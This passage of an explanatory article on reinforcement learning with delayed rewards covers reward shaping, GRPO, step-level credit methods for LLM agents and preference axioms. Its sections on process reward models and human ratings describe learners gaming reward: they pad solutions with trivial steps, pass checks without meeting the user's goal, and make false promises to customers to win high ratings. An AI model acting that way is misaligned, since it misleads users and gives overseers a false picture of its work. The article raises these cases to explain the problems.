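The method scales the potential to lie between 0 and 0.9 and sets it to 0 at terminal states. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1, so the shaped reward for the final step is always at least 0.1. If the potential just before the goal could exceed 1, the final step could look like a loss at first. In two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, the method reportedly reduced how much experience the agent needed. It suits tasks like opening a drawer, where progress is visible, but an image may not show how many payments have already been made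 towards a late payoff.

### Potentials that change during training

The image-based potential changes whenever the scoring network receives new labels. Policy invariance can still hold, but only if the potentials cancel. Many learners store past steps with their rewards and train on them repeatedly, so the stored rewards may reflect different versions of the potential. Suppose the potential after five payments is 15 when the learner records the step into that state, and 12 when it records the step out. Shaping adds 15 and then subtracts 12, leaving an extra 3 that comes from neither the task nor valid shaping. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by recalculating the shaping rewards of all stored steps each time they update the potential.

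*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose extra rewards change during training, including exploration bonuses, human feedback and potentials that come from value estimates. It separates methods that add to the task's reward from those that replace it, and examines when guarantees for the best policy still hold with stored experience, bootstrapped estimates and rescaled rewards. It is still unknown how quickly a shaping reward can change before learning becomes unstable. A potential that adapts quickly uses new knowledge sooner, but it also changes the values that the learner is trying to estimate.

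## How are language models and recommender systems trained when outcomes come late?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical reward as 0 for every token until the answer is complete, then one outcome reward for the whole answer. For a mathematics problem, the outcome reward might be 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.

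Many language models also work as agents. An agent writes a command, such as a web search or a change to a calendar, reads the result, and writes the next command. It may take dozens of turns before anyone can tell whether the agent has done the job, and the outcome reward still comes only at the end.

With an outcome reward, the investment project would give 0 for each payment, 1 for finishing and 0 for quitting. It would no longer have a net-negative stretch, but quitting after 19 payments would earn the same reward as never starting.

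### Comparing attempts at the same task

A value estimate could help here, but it needs a separate network. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a value network about as large as the language model takes a lot of memory and can make training unstable. According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a value network dominate current practice, and nearly all methods use Monte Carlo returns.

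The best-known of these is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage depends on how its reward $R_i$ compares with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. A success has a larger advantage when successes are rarer, rising to +2.65 if only one of the eight attempts succeeds.

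GRPO subtracts the mean reward when it computes advantages, so negative rewards can work the same way as positive ones. Rewards of 0 for success and −1 for failure give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

All the turns in an attempt receive the same credit. If a successful agent takes 30 turns and wastes ten of them, all 30 receive +1.73. If another agent does everything right until a mistake on its last turn, the 29 good turns receive −0.58 along with the bad one. These errors average out over many attempts. A pointless turn that appears in all eight attempts receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which adds up to zero. But as with any Monte Carlo method, this can take a lot of attempts.

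A group also teaches nothing if all its attempts fail, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 43% of groups. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups. (A group in which every attempt succeeds is just as uninformative.)

With the original rewards of the investment project, GRPO would train the learner to quit. Suppose the learner tosses a coin before each payment to decide whether to quit. In a typical group of eight attempts, it quits four times at once, twice after one payment, once after two and once after three. The mean return is −0.875, so quitting at once has an advantage of +0.83, while the attempt with three payments has −2.02. An outcome reward would avoid this, but the learner could learn nothing until it finished the project by chance, which happens in about one in 131,000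 groups.

### Learning from failures alone

A model can still learn from a group of failed attempts if the designer doesn't subtract the group's mean reward. For example, the designer could give each failure a reward of −1 and make no update after a success. The model then learns only what to avoid, so it matters which other responses gain the probability that the failed ones lose.

A language model choosing among three answers might give the first, which is wrong, a probability of 60%, the correct one 30% and another wrong one 10%. It computes these probabilities from scores, one per answer, using a formula called the softmax. If the model picks the first answer and receives a reward of −1, an update of size η lowers that answer's score by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability, and raises every other answer's score by η times that answer's own probability. With η = 1, the first two answers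 each end up at 44% and the third at 12%. The correct answer gains the most because it started with a higher probability than the other wrong answer.

Penalizing wrong answers is useful when a model can already produce several reasonable approaches but tends to produce a bad one. It helps little when the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, because almost all the probability taken from the penalized answer goes to other wrong answers.

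Rewarding only successes can instead make other correct solutions less likely. If the model picks the correct answer and receives +1, an update of the same size raises that answer's probability from 30% to 59% and lowers the probability of the other two. Those two are wrong, but an open-ended task can have many correct solutions, and the unrewarded ones would become less likely in the same way. Penalising failures leaves these alternatives available, so the model is more likely to find a different solution if it makes several attempts.

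### Checking progress after every turn

Failed attempts often differ in how close they came to success. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to move a wake-up alarm to six o'clock and switch off two other alarms. One agent only reads the list of alarms before declaring the job done. Another moves the wake-up alarm but switches off only one of the other two. Both agents receive the same outcome reward because both failed the task.

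Programs that decide whether a task succeeded often consist of several separate checks, three in this case. ProCredit runs these checks after every turn instead of only at the end. If $\Phi_t$ is the share of checks passed after turn $t$, the reward for that turn is

$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with $c = 0.5$. The agent also receives the ordinary outcome reward $R$ at the end. The total score is 0 for the agent that only read the list, 0.33 for the one that completed two changes, and 1.5 for an agent that completes all three.

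ProCredit uses these scores in the GRPO formula, then adds a second advantage for each turn. This is the return from that turn onwards,

$$G_t = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

minus the mean of $G$ over all turns in the group. In the second agent's attempt, $G$ is 0.33 for reading the list and for moving the wake-up alarm, 0.17 for switching off an alarm, and 0 for declaring the job done too early. Reading the list changes nothing by itself, but it gets as much credit as the change that follows it.

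The checks work like a potential function, except that Ma and colleagues don't set the final potential to 0. Setting it to 0 would cancel the progress rewards over the whole attempt, and failed attempts would have equal scores again. They prove that the best policy still stays the same if the agent can complete the task every time. Otherwise, an agent that never succeeds can score higher than one that sometimes does. For example, an agent that always passes nine checks out of ten but never succeeds scores 0.45, while an agent that succeeds in 25% of its attempts and passes no checks in the others averages 0.375.

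ProCredit was tested with language models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. The models completed 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7% of the tasks, compared with 66.3%, 72.8% and 75.0% for GRPO. ProCredit beat the best method without progress rewards by 4.1 percentage points on the smallest model, but by only 0.2 on the largest. Larger models fail less often, so there is less information to recover from their failures.

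Much of the gain comes from giving credit to the right turns. When the researchers added the final share of passed checks to the score but gave every turn the same credit, the smallest model completed 65.4% of tasks, slightly fewer than with GRPO. ProCredit also beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points in a second environment, ToolSandbox, but with only 21 tasks, that is a difference of less than one task per run.

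### Does a discount help?

According to Yang and colleagues, developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 for language models because every answer has a finite length. If rewards were discounted at every token with γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens later would keep about 0.004% of its value. Discounting once per turn is milder, and some agent methods use it. GiGPO, which compares turns that start from the same situation in different attempts, uses γ = 0.95 by default.

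Ma and colleagues cite two 2025 works, GEM (a collection of training environments) and a practical guide to training agents, which argue that a discount factor γ below 1 doesn't fit with comparing groups of attempts. Discounting gives every turn its own return, but the GRPO formula has only one number for each attempt.

A discount can be useful when a quick success is better than a slow one. For example, an agent might have to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the number is higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes at most six guesses, while counting up from 1 takes 25.5 on average. If the agent has enough turns, both strategies return 1 at γ = 1. At γ = 0.95, halving returns at least 0.77 and counting about 0.37, so training favors halving.

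A harder task may need more turns. Adding one turn that changes nothing reduces the credit for every earlier turn by $1-\gamma$ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces the value of later rewards by 5%, even if the agent uses that turn to check its work.

To measure the effect, they trained ProCredit with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1. Removing the discount raised the success rate by about 3 points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 13 for the largest. For the middle model, the results by difficulty were as follows:

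| Tasks | Turns at γ = 0.95 | Turns at γ = 1 | Success at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 | 16.4 | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| Medium | 18.0 | 21.5 | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Hard | 24.1 | 31.2 | 9.8% | 19.4% |

With the discount, the model took fewer turns at every level and succeeded half as often on hard tasks. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90% of the time. This fell to between 5% and 16% when credit for the same attempts was recalculated without the discount (γ = 1).

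The discount applied to the credit for each turn but not to the comparison between whole attempts. The two parts of the update therefore optimized slightly different objectives, and some of the damage may come from that conflict. But removing the discount from GiGPO also improved its results, by 5.5 points for the middle-sized model and 17.4 for the largest, though hardly at all for the smallest.

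### Hindsight without a separate model

Progress checks need an environment that shows how much of the task is complete. Hindsight methods instead use the final outcome to estimate which actions helped. The original hindsight method needs a separately trained model to estimate how likely each action was, given what happened later.

Tan and colleagues get this probability from the language model. Their method, HCAPO, gives the model the successful final state and calculates the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. This adds about 8% to the training time, because the model only scores text it has already written. HCAPO then divides each action's score by the average score in the same attempt and multiplies the outcome reward by this ratio. It uses the result to calculate a second advantage, which it adds to the one from GRPO.

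Dividing by the attempt's average makes the calculation easier, but it changes what the ratio measures. Suppose knowing the outcome raises the probability of a decisive action from 0.2 to 0.6, so its original hindsight ratio is 3. A routine click has a probability of 0.99 either way, so its original ratio is 1. If the average score in the attempt is 0.8, HCAPO's ratio is 0.75 for the decisive action and 1.24 for the routine click. An obvious action can therefore get more credit than a surprising one that decided the outcome. HCAPO limits the harm by setting negative hindsight advantages to 0 in successful attempts, so the decisive action still keeps its credit from GRPO.

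Researchers test many of these methods on ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere else. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that fits a description. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded in 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. On WebShop, it succeeded in 73.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO and 72.8% for GiGPO. HCAPO is clearly better than GRPO on both tests, but its lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs. Tan and colleagues also took the GRPO and GiGPO results from earlier publications instead of repeating the training.

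HCAPO's agents took about 5.8 steps on WebShop, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, so shorter attempts don't always lower the success rate. The reported share of "redundant" actions also fell during training. However, an action counted as redundant if its hindsight probability was 0.9 or lower, so the share would also fall if the model simply became more certain of its choices.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model at all. If an action always leads to the same next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule reduces the hindsight ratio to

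$$\frac{P(\text{success from the next state})}{P(\text{success from the current state})}$$

GraphHCA estimates these probabilities by combining all attempts at a task into one graph, in which identical states become a single point. The credit for each step is the logarithm of the ratio. GraphHCA compares this credit with the credit for other actions from the same state and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

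Suppose eight attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. The agent chooses product A in four attempts, and three of them succeed. It chooses product B in the other four, and one succeeds. The chance of success is 0.5 from the results page, 0.75 after choosing A and 0.25 after choosing B. Dividing the chance after each choice by the chance from the results page gives ratios of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The credit is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so choosing A gets +0.41 and choosing B gets −0.69. Choosing A gets this positive step-level credit even in the attempt that later fails. GraphHCA also applies a small discount, which this example leaves out.

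In the investment project, each payment doubles a coin-tossing learner's chance of finishing, so every payment would have the same credit of +0.69. That would be an excellent signal, but GraphHCA raises every probability below 0.01 to 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. The first 13 payments would therefore have a credit of 0, even with exact probabilities. In practice, the learner would also have to finish once before getting any credit, because a graph without any successes contains no differences to reward.

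GraphHCA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 82.4% on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model. The strongest competing method, which rewards steps that shorten the path to success, reached 94.1% and 82.0%. To find the source of the improvement, Zhu and colleagues tested a version that scored each state by its best continuation instead of its average one. This lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 95.7% to 90.1%. How often an action led to success therefore seems to be useful information that the best single case leaves out.

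The gains over GRPO in the two hindsight papers aren't comparable, because GRPO scored differently in each. On WebShop with the larger model, it scored 66.1% in the comparison by Tan and colleagues and 75.4% in the one by Zhu and colleagues. The second score is higher than HCAPO's 73.8%. Differences in the training set-up can evidently matter as much as the method for assigning credit.

### Mixing coarse and fine credit

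Credit for single steps is more specific than credit for a whole attempt, but it relies on fewer comparisons, so it is noisier. GiGPO combines the two in a fixed proportion. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method called GACA, which changes the proportion from turn to turn. If $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole attempt and $A^S$ that of the step, GACA uses

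$$(1-\lambda_t)\,A^E + \lambda_t\,A^S, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

The number $c_t$ measures how improbable the model's tokens were on that turn, compared with the average turn in the same attempt. An average turn has $c_t = 1$ and takes 75% of its credit from the step, while a turn twice as surprising takes all of it from there. The idea is that the model is uncertain when it has real alternatives, which is when its choice matters most. But uncertainty over wording can also raise $c_t$, even if every wording leads to the same action.

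On ALFWorld, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 96.9% of tasks with GACA. The researchers also tried five fixed proportions of attempt-level and step-level credit. Using either kind alone gave about 85%, and the best mixture gave 93.1%. When they kept GACA's values of $c_t$ but shuffled them among the turns of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%. This is the best evidence for the method, because it shows that the values have to go to the right turns.

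The evidence is still thin, because the researchers trained only one model of each size. The reported spread comes from testing one trained model three times, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The researchers also tested the model every five updates and reported the best result, at update 275. After 150 updates the model had reached 92.2%, while GraphHCA reached 95.7% after as many updates with a model of the same size.

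### Letting the model cite its decisive turns

Agents that search for information can fill their context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. A common remedy is to have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) also uses these summaries to assign credit. The model has to cite the turns that provided the important evidence, and cited turns receive more credit if the attempt succeeds.

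A model could exploit this by citing every turn, so Self-Credit compares citations across the group. It treats two searches as the same if they return largely the same documents. A search gets a larger bonus if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite it, and loses its bonus if both successful and failed attempts cite it. It gets a stronger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it.

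The researchers trained models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches in a fixed collection of documents. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 47.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 41.4% for the next-best method. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 40.6% correctly, compared with 27.7% and 32.1%. The test had only 83 questions, so the lead over the next-best method is about five questions for the larger model and seven for the smaller one. Part of the lead over GRPO comes from the summaries, because a method with summaries but no citations scored 36.9% with the larger model and 32.1% with the smaller one.

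Removing the extra penalty for repeated failures lowered accuracy to 34.9% for the larger model and 26.5% for the smaller one, which began to search excessively and failed to settle on an answer. Both results are worse than those without any comparison across the group (41.0% and 28.9%). Citing random turns instead of the model's own choices gave 38.6% and 32.5%, so the model's citations contain useful information.

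The table compares each of the five step-level methods with GRPO and with the strongest other method in the same paper. Some of the baseline results come from earlier work with different settings.

| Method | Source of the extra credit | Test and model size | GRPO | Strongest other method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | The model's view of its actions after a success | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
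| GraphHCA | Success rates from shared states | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 73.4% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| GACA | A mixture that depends on uncertainty | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Self-Credit | The model's citations, compared across attempts | BrowseComp-Plus, 32 billion | 33.3% | 41.4% | 47.0% |
| ProCredit | Checks on the environment | AppWorld, 9 billion | 72.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |

Every method improves on GRPO, in most cases by more than chance is likely to explain. It's much harder to say which is best, because the leads over other step-level methods are small and ALFWorld scores have little room left to improve.

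### Process reward models

There may be no program that can check a half-finished mathematical proof or essay. Developers can then train a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. People can create the training data by labeling every step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. A cheaper way is to stop after a step, have a language model complete the solution many times, and use the share of correct completions as the step's label. If 12 of 16 completions are correct, the label is 0.75.

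This is a Monte Carlo estimate of the state's value under the model that wrote the completions. It isn't quite the same as whether the step is right, because a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after a correct step. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which these labels were often worse than human labels, but improved with a filter that combined both.

A learner can also find ways to raise the score without solving more problems. If a designer adds up the scores for each step, a correct solution with five steps scored 1 each earns 5. A solution with 20 trivial but true steps scored 0.9 each earns 18, whether or not it reaches the answer. These steps form another positive circuit, as staying between the flags did for the skiing agent. Rewarding only the change in score from one step to the next removes this incentive, as it does in potential-based shaping.

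It doesn't remove errors in the scores. If the process reward model gives confident but wrong arguments a high score, the learner can earn reward by writing them, particularly if the designer keeps the final score as part of the reward. The risk is greater when the learner produces the score. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a model rewarded for predicting its own intermediate signal can get better at the prediction without completing more tasks. Progress checks are harder to exploit because the agent has to change the environment to pass them, but they can miss failures they don't test for. An agent that switches off all three alarms and then sets a new one may pass the checks without doing what the user wanted.

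*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, warns that evaluation can miss errors that training has encouraged if the training and evaluation signals are based on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

### How long are the tests?

WebShop allows 15 steps and ALFWorld allows 50. On AppWorld, ProCredit's agents took between 16 and 34 turns on average, depending on the difficulty. Self-Credit's agents took about 40 on BrowseComp-Plus. These tasks are long compared with a single answer, but a simulator can run any of them from start to finish quickly.

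Chen and colleagues conclude that a single outcome reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step would complete 61% of tasks with 50 steps but only 0.004% of tasks with 1,000. If it attempted each task in groups of eight, more than 99.9% of the groups for the longer tasks would contain no success. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so their success rate should fall more slowly.

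Slow tasks are also difficult to repeat as often as training requires. For AppWorld, Ma and colleagues made 50 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, for a total of 10,000 attempts. If each attempt took a day, training would take at least 50 days even if all the attempts within an update ran at the same time, because the updates have to follow one another.

GiGPO and GraphHCA also need different attempts to pass through the same states. This happens often in an online shop with fixed pages, but two agents that have each worked on a large program for a day will probably never have exactly the same files. ProCredit doesn't need shared states, but it does need checks that pass one after another. If they all pass on the last turn, it provides no more information about the earlier turns than GRPO does.

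These tests therefore give good reason to prefer step-level credit for tasks of up to about 50 turns. They don't show how well the same methods would work on tasks that last days. (Chen and colleagues note that the length of task frontier models can complete has grown roughly exponentially, so the training tests are short even by the standards of what agents already do.)

### Acting before the outcome is known

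In the examples so far, the learner could wait for the outcome before updating its policy, but a recommender system often can't. Suppose a podcast service wants to recommend shows that people will still enjoy two months from now. If it waits 60 days to learn how each recommendation turned out, it will keep recommending poor shows in the meantime and have no outcome data on new ones.

The service can instead use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts the late one. Let $X$ be what a listener does in the first week and $Y$ the number of days on which they listen over the next 60. From older shows, the service can learn how $Y$ depends on $X$. It then estimates the value of recommending a new show $a$ as

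$$\hat v(a) = \sum_x P(X = x \mid a)\;\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$$

This works like bootstrapping in TD learning. It gives the correct answer if two listeners with the same first week have the same expected future, regardless of which show they heard. This condition is a version of the Markov property, because $X$ must contain everything about the show that matters for $Y$.

Suppose that, for older shows, people who played at least three episodes in the first week went on to listen on 20 of the 60 days, and everyone else on 4. Half the listeners of a sensational new show play that many episodes in the first week, so its estimated value is 12 days. Only 30% of a quieter show's listeners do, so its estimate is 8.8 days, and the service recommends the sensational show. But if the sensational show's keen listeners soon tire of it and listen on only 10 days, its true value is 7 days, and the quieter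 show would have been the better choice.

The service can reduce this risk by combining the early estimate with late outcomes as they arrive. Suppose it treats the estimate of 12 as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4, while the outcomes of individual listeners vary with a standard deviation of 16. After $n$ complete outcomes with an average of 7, the best combined estimate under the usual assumption of normal distributions is

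$$\frac{16}{n+16}\cdot 12 + \frac{n}{n+16}\cdot 7$$

This drops below 8.8 after 29 outcomes. If the service had set the early estimate's standard deviation too low, at 1, it would have needed 456 outcomes. A system that combines early and late data can still be slow to correct for a bad surrogate if it gives the surrogate too much weight.

The recommender also has to keep recommending shows whose value is uncertain, or it will never collect the late outcomes that could correct its estimates. The recommendations themselves can change the relationship between $X$ and $Y$. Once podcast makers learn that three episodes in the first week will get a show recommended, they can split long episodes into short ones, which raises the surrogate without making people enjoy the shows more.

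To train a language model on human ratings, developers usually have people compare two answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. People normally compare the answers before anyone has acted on them, so a rating of advice on a purchase or a medical question is a forecast of how useful the advice will be. The language model can influence that forecast by sounding confident.

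A customer might ask a shop's AI assistant for a television with a feature that none of the shop's televisions have. An honest answer would disappoint the customer and get an immediate rating of 0.4, while a false promise would get 0.9. Training on these ratings would teach the assistant to make false promises, even though every customer rated their experience sincerely.

One remedy is to rate an answer only after its consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would take too long, so the designer can have a second language model simulate them. In this example, the simulated customer buys the television, takes it home and looks for the feature. A person, or another model playing the customer, sees this outcome and then rates the original answer. The false promise might now get 0.1 and the honest answer 0.5, so training favours honesty.

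The simulation is still another surrogate for the late outcome, however. If the simulated customer discovers that the feature is missing with probability $q$ and otherwise remains satisfied, the false promise has an average rating of $0.9 - 0.8q$. The honest answer is rated higher only if $q$ is above one half. If the simulated customer fails to discover the problem more than half the time, the assistant would still learn to make the promise, and it would have an added incentive to prefer false claims that the simulated customer is unlikely to check.

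## Can one additive reward represent what we want from a whole trajectory?

Every method described so far tries to maximize a sum of rewards. If the designer has a goal that no sum can represent, better credit assignment only helps the learner pursue the wrong one. Goals that don't fit a sum are easy to find when a stretch of rewards is net-negative, because people often care about how the stretch unfolds as well as the final total.

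### Three wishes

The investor who refuses to let her running total fall below −15 judges whole sequences of gains and losses. She might also prefer sequences that improve over ones that decline, or give the most weight to the worst moment and the end.

A plain sum doesn't enforce the −15 limit because it depends only on the final total. Discounting doesn't enforce it either, since a large enough later reward outweighs any earlier loss. At γ = 0.9, (−16, +40) is worth 20 and (−10, +30) is worth 17, so the learner prefers the sequence that breaks the limit.

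For the second wish, compare a rising sequence with the same numbers in reverse:

| γ | Value of (1, 2, 3) | Value of (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.23 | 5.61 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 6.83 | 6.41 |

The decline has the higher return when γ is below 1, and the improvement does when γ is above 1. However, a γ above 1 favours late rewards even when they don't improve at every step. At γ = 1.1, (0, 7, 5) is worth 13.75 and (2, 4, 6) is worth 13.66, although only the second improves throughout. In a task without an end, a learner with this γ would also postpone a reward of 10 forever, because the reward would be worth 11 after one step and 12.1 after two.

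Suppose the investor scores a sequence by averaging its worst and last numbers, which is a simple version of the third wish. She gives (−8, −8) a score of −8 and (−8, −8, −5) a score of −6.5, so she prefers the longer one. But the longer one has a lower sum, −21 instead of −16. Its discounted sum is also lower for any positive γ, because the third number adds another loss.

But under the reward hypothesis, a designer can use any rewards whose sum ranks the sequences as the investor does. They don't have to be the investor's gains and losses.

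### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when such numbers exist. They start with a person's preferences over histories, which are complete records of observations and actions, and over lotteries that lead to different histories with known probabilities. Their first four conditions are the axioms of rational choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s.

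Completeness means the person either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Independence means if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C. Continuity means if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B.

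Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person satisfies all four axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function $u$. To find $u$, we can give the best history a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between quitting a project for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best history and a 30% chance of the worst, quitting has a utility of 0.7. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves her preferences unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, therefore argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning apart from the preferences that the rewards represent.

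These four axioms already guarantee a sum of rewards. If the learner adds a step $t$ to a history $h$, the designer can reward the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate utilities cancel, and the rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. (RUDDER's redistributed rewards are changes of the same kind, in the expected return.)

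This covers all three wishes. Suppose the investor's utility is her final total, minus 1,000 if the running total ever fell below −15. In the investment project, the sixteenth payment then gets a reward of −1,001 and every other step keeps its original reward. For the third wish, the sequence (−8, −8, −5) gets rewards of −8, 0 and +1.5, which add up to the score of −6.5. The last loss gets a positive reward because it makes the sequence end more mildly.

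(The penalty of 1,000 has to be finite. If the investor refused every gamble with any chance of breaking the limit, however small, she would violate continuity.)

However, the reward for a step now depends on everything before it. A loss of 5 gets a reward of +1.5 if it follows two losses of 8, but −5 if it comes first. Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating such a reward can require remembering the whole history, which may be too much for a real learner or the person training it.

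### A reward that depends only on the latest step

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Such a reward exists only if the person's preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step $t$ in front of both. The person may now care less about the difference between them, but it has to shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step:

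$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr]$$

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, so that it doesn't rely on utilities. If $\gamma(t)=1$, the first lottery is a coin toss between A with the extra step and B without it, and the second is a coin toss between B with the extra step and A without it. Both give even chances of A and B and a 50% chance of the extra step, so the person shouldn't care which lottery she gets. For a smaller $\gamma(t)$, the lotteries use different odds.

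Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 exist such that

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

One direction of the proof takes one line. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the fifth axiom becomes $u(t\cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, so the reward for step $t$ is $u(t)$, the utility of that step alone.

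This is White's transition-dependent discount, and the person's preferences determine its size. If one payment has a utility of −1 and two payments have a utility of −1.9, the discount on a payment is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers rewards and discounts this way from preferences over histories of at most two steps. The theorem also covers endless tasks, where one policy counts as better than another if, from some length onwards, the person always prefers the histories it produces.

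The −15 limit violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the investor can either take 5 immediately or start a small project that costs 1 on each of ten steps and then pays 25. In some cases she has already paid a fee of 10, and the state doesn't include her balance.

| Choice | Utility without the fee | Utility after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Small project | +15 | −995 |
| Taking 5 immediately | +5 | −5 |

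Without the fee, the project is better by 10. After the fee, the project takes the running total down to −20 and is worse by 990. To turn a difference of 10 into −990, the discount on the fee would have to be −99. But a discount between 0 and 1 can't reverse the sign of a difference, so no Markov reward can represent this wish.

A penalty on the sixteenth payment worked in the original project because the state included the number of payments. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the learner does. So if only the designer can see the balance, the designer could still assign the right rewards, but the learner wouldn't know which payment will bring the penalty.

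The other two wishes also break the axiom. Suppose the investor adds 1 to her total for every rise and subtracts 1 for every fall. With no earlier reward, 3 is two points better than 1, and 5 is two points better than 3. After a reward of 2, the gap between 3 and 1 grows to four points, because 3 is a rise and 1 is a fall, but the gap between 5 and 3 stays at two, because both are rises. No single discount on the first step fits both cases. With the third wish, a loss of 5 is worse than nothing at the start, but after a loss of 8 it is better than stopping.

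### Memorylessness and additivity

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had earlier added other conditions to the four axioms. One is memorylessness, which means that a person's preference between two futures that start from the same state doesn't depend on how she reached that state. The investor's choice between the project and the 5 violates this condition.

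Memorylessness leads to a utility of the form

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$$

where the multiplier $m(t)$ can be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues proved that, together with the first four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if the discount can exceed 1.

Memoryless preferences can still be surprising. Suppose a person can take one of two jobs. The first has a reward of 1 but halves the value of everything after it, while the second has a reward of 0 and leaves later values unchanged. After either job, she can choose a future worth 10 or one worth 8. She prefers the future worth 10 in both cases, so her preferences are memoryless. But the first job followed by the better future is worth 1 + 5 = 6, while the second job followed by the worse future is worth 8, so she prefers the second combination even though its job has a lower reward and its future is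 worse.

Under a stronger condition, additivity, a person can improve each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that additivity makes every multiplier 1, so the utility is a plain sum of rewards. This excludes discounting, unless the discount represents a chance that the process ends.

The paper's strongest condition, path-obliviousness, means that only the first and last states matter. The utility is then $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$, the same difference in potentials used in reward shaping. The paper gives chess and freestyle swimming as examples where only the result matters, and figure skating and diving as examples where the whole performance does. The investor's three wishes also depend on the whole sequence, so two sequences with the same start and the same final total can have very different utilities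 for her.

### The cliff example

The −15 limit can't be expressed as a Markov reward because it depends on the past. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis showed that a fixed discount can fail to represent what we want even when the past doesn't matter.

An agent walks forever along the side of a cliff, on a low, middle or high path. Always staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also gives utilities to four routes that end on the low path:

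| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Stay on the high path for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
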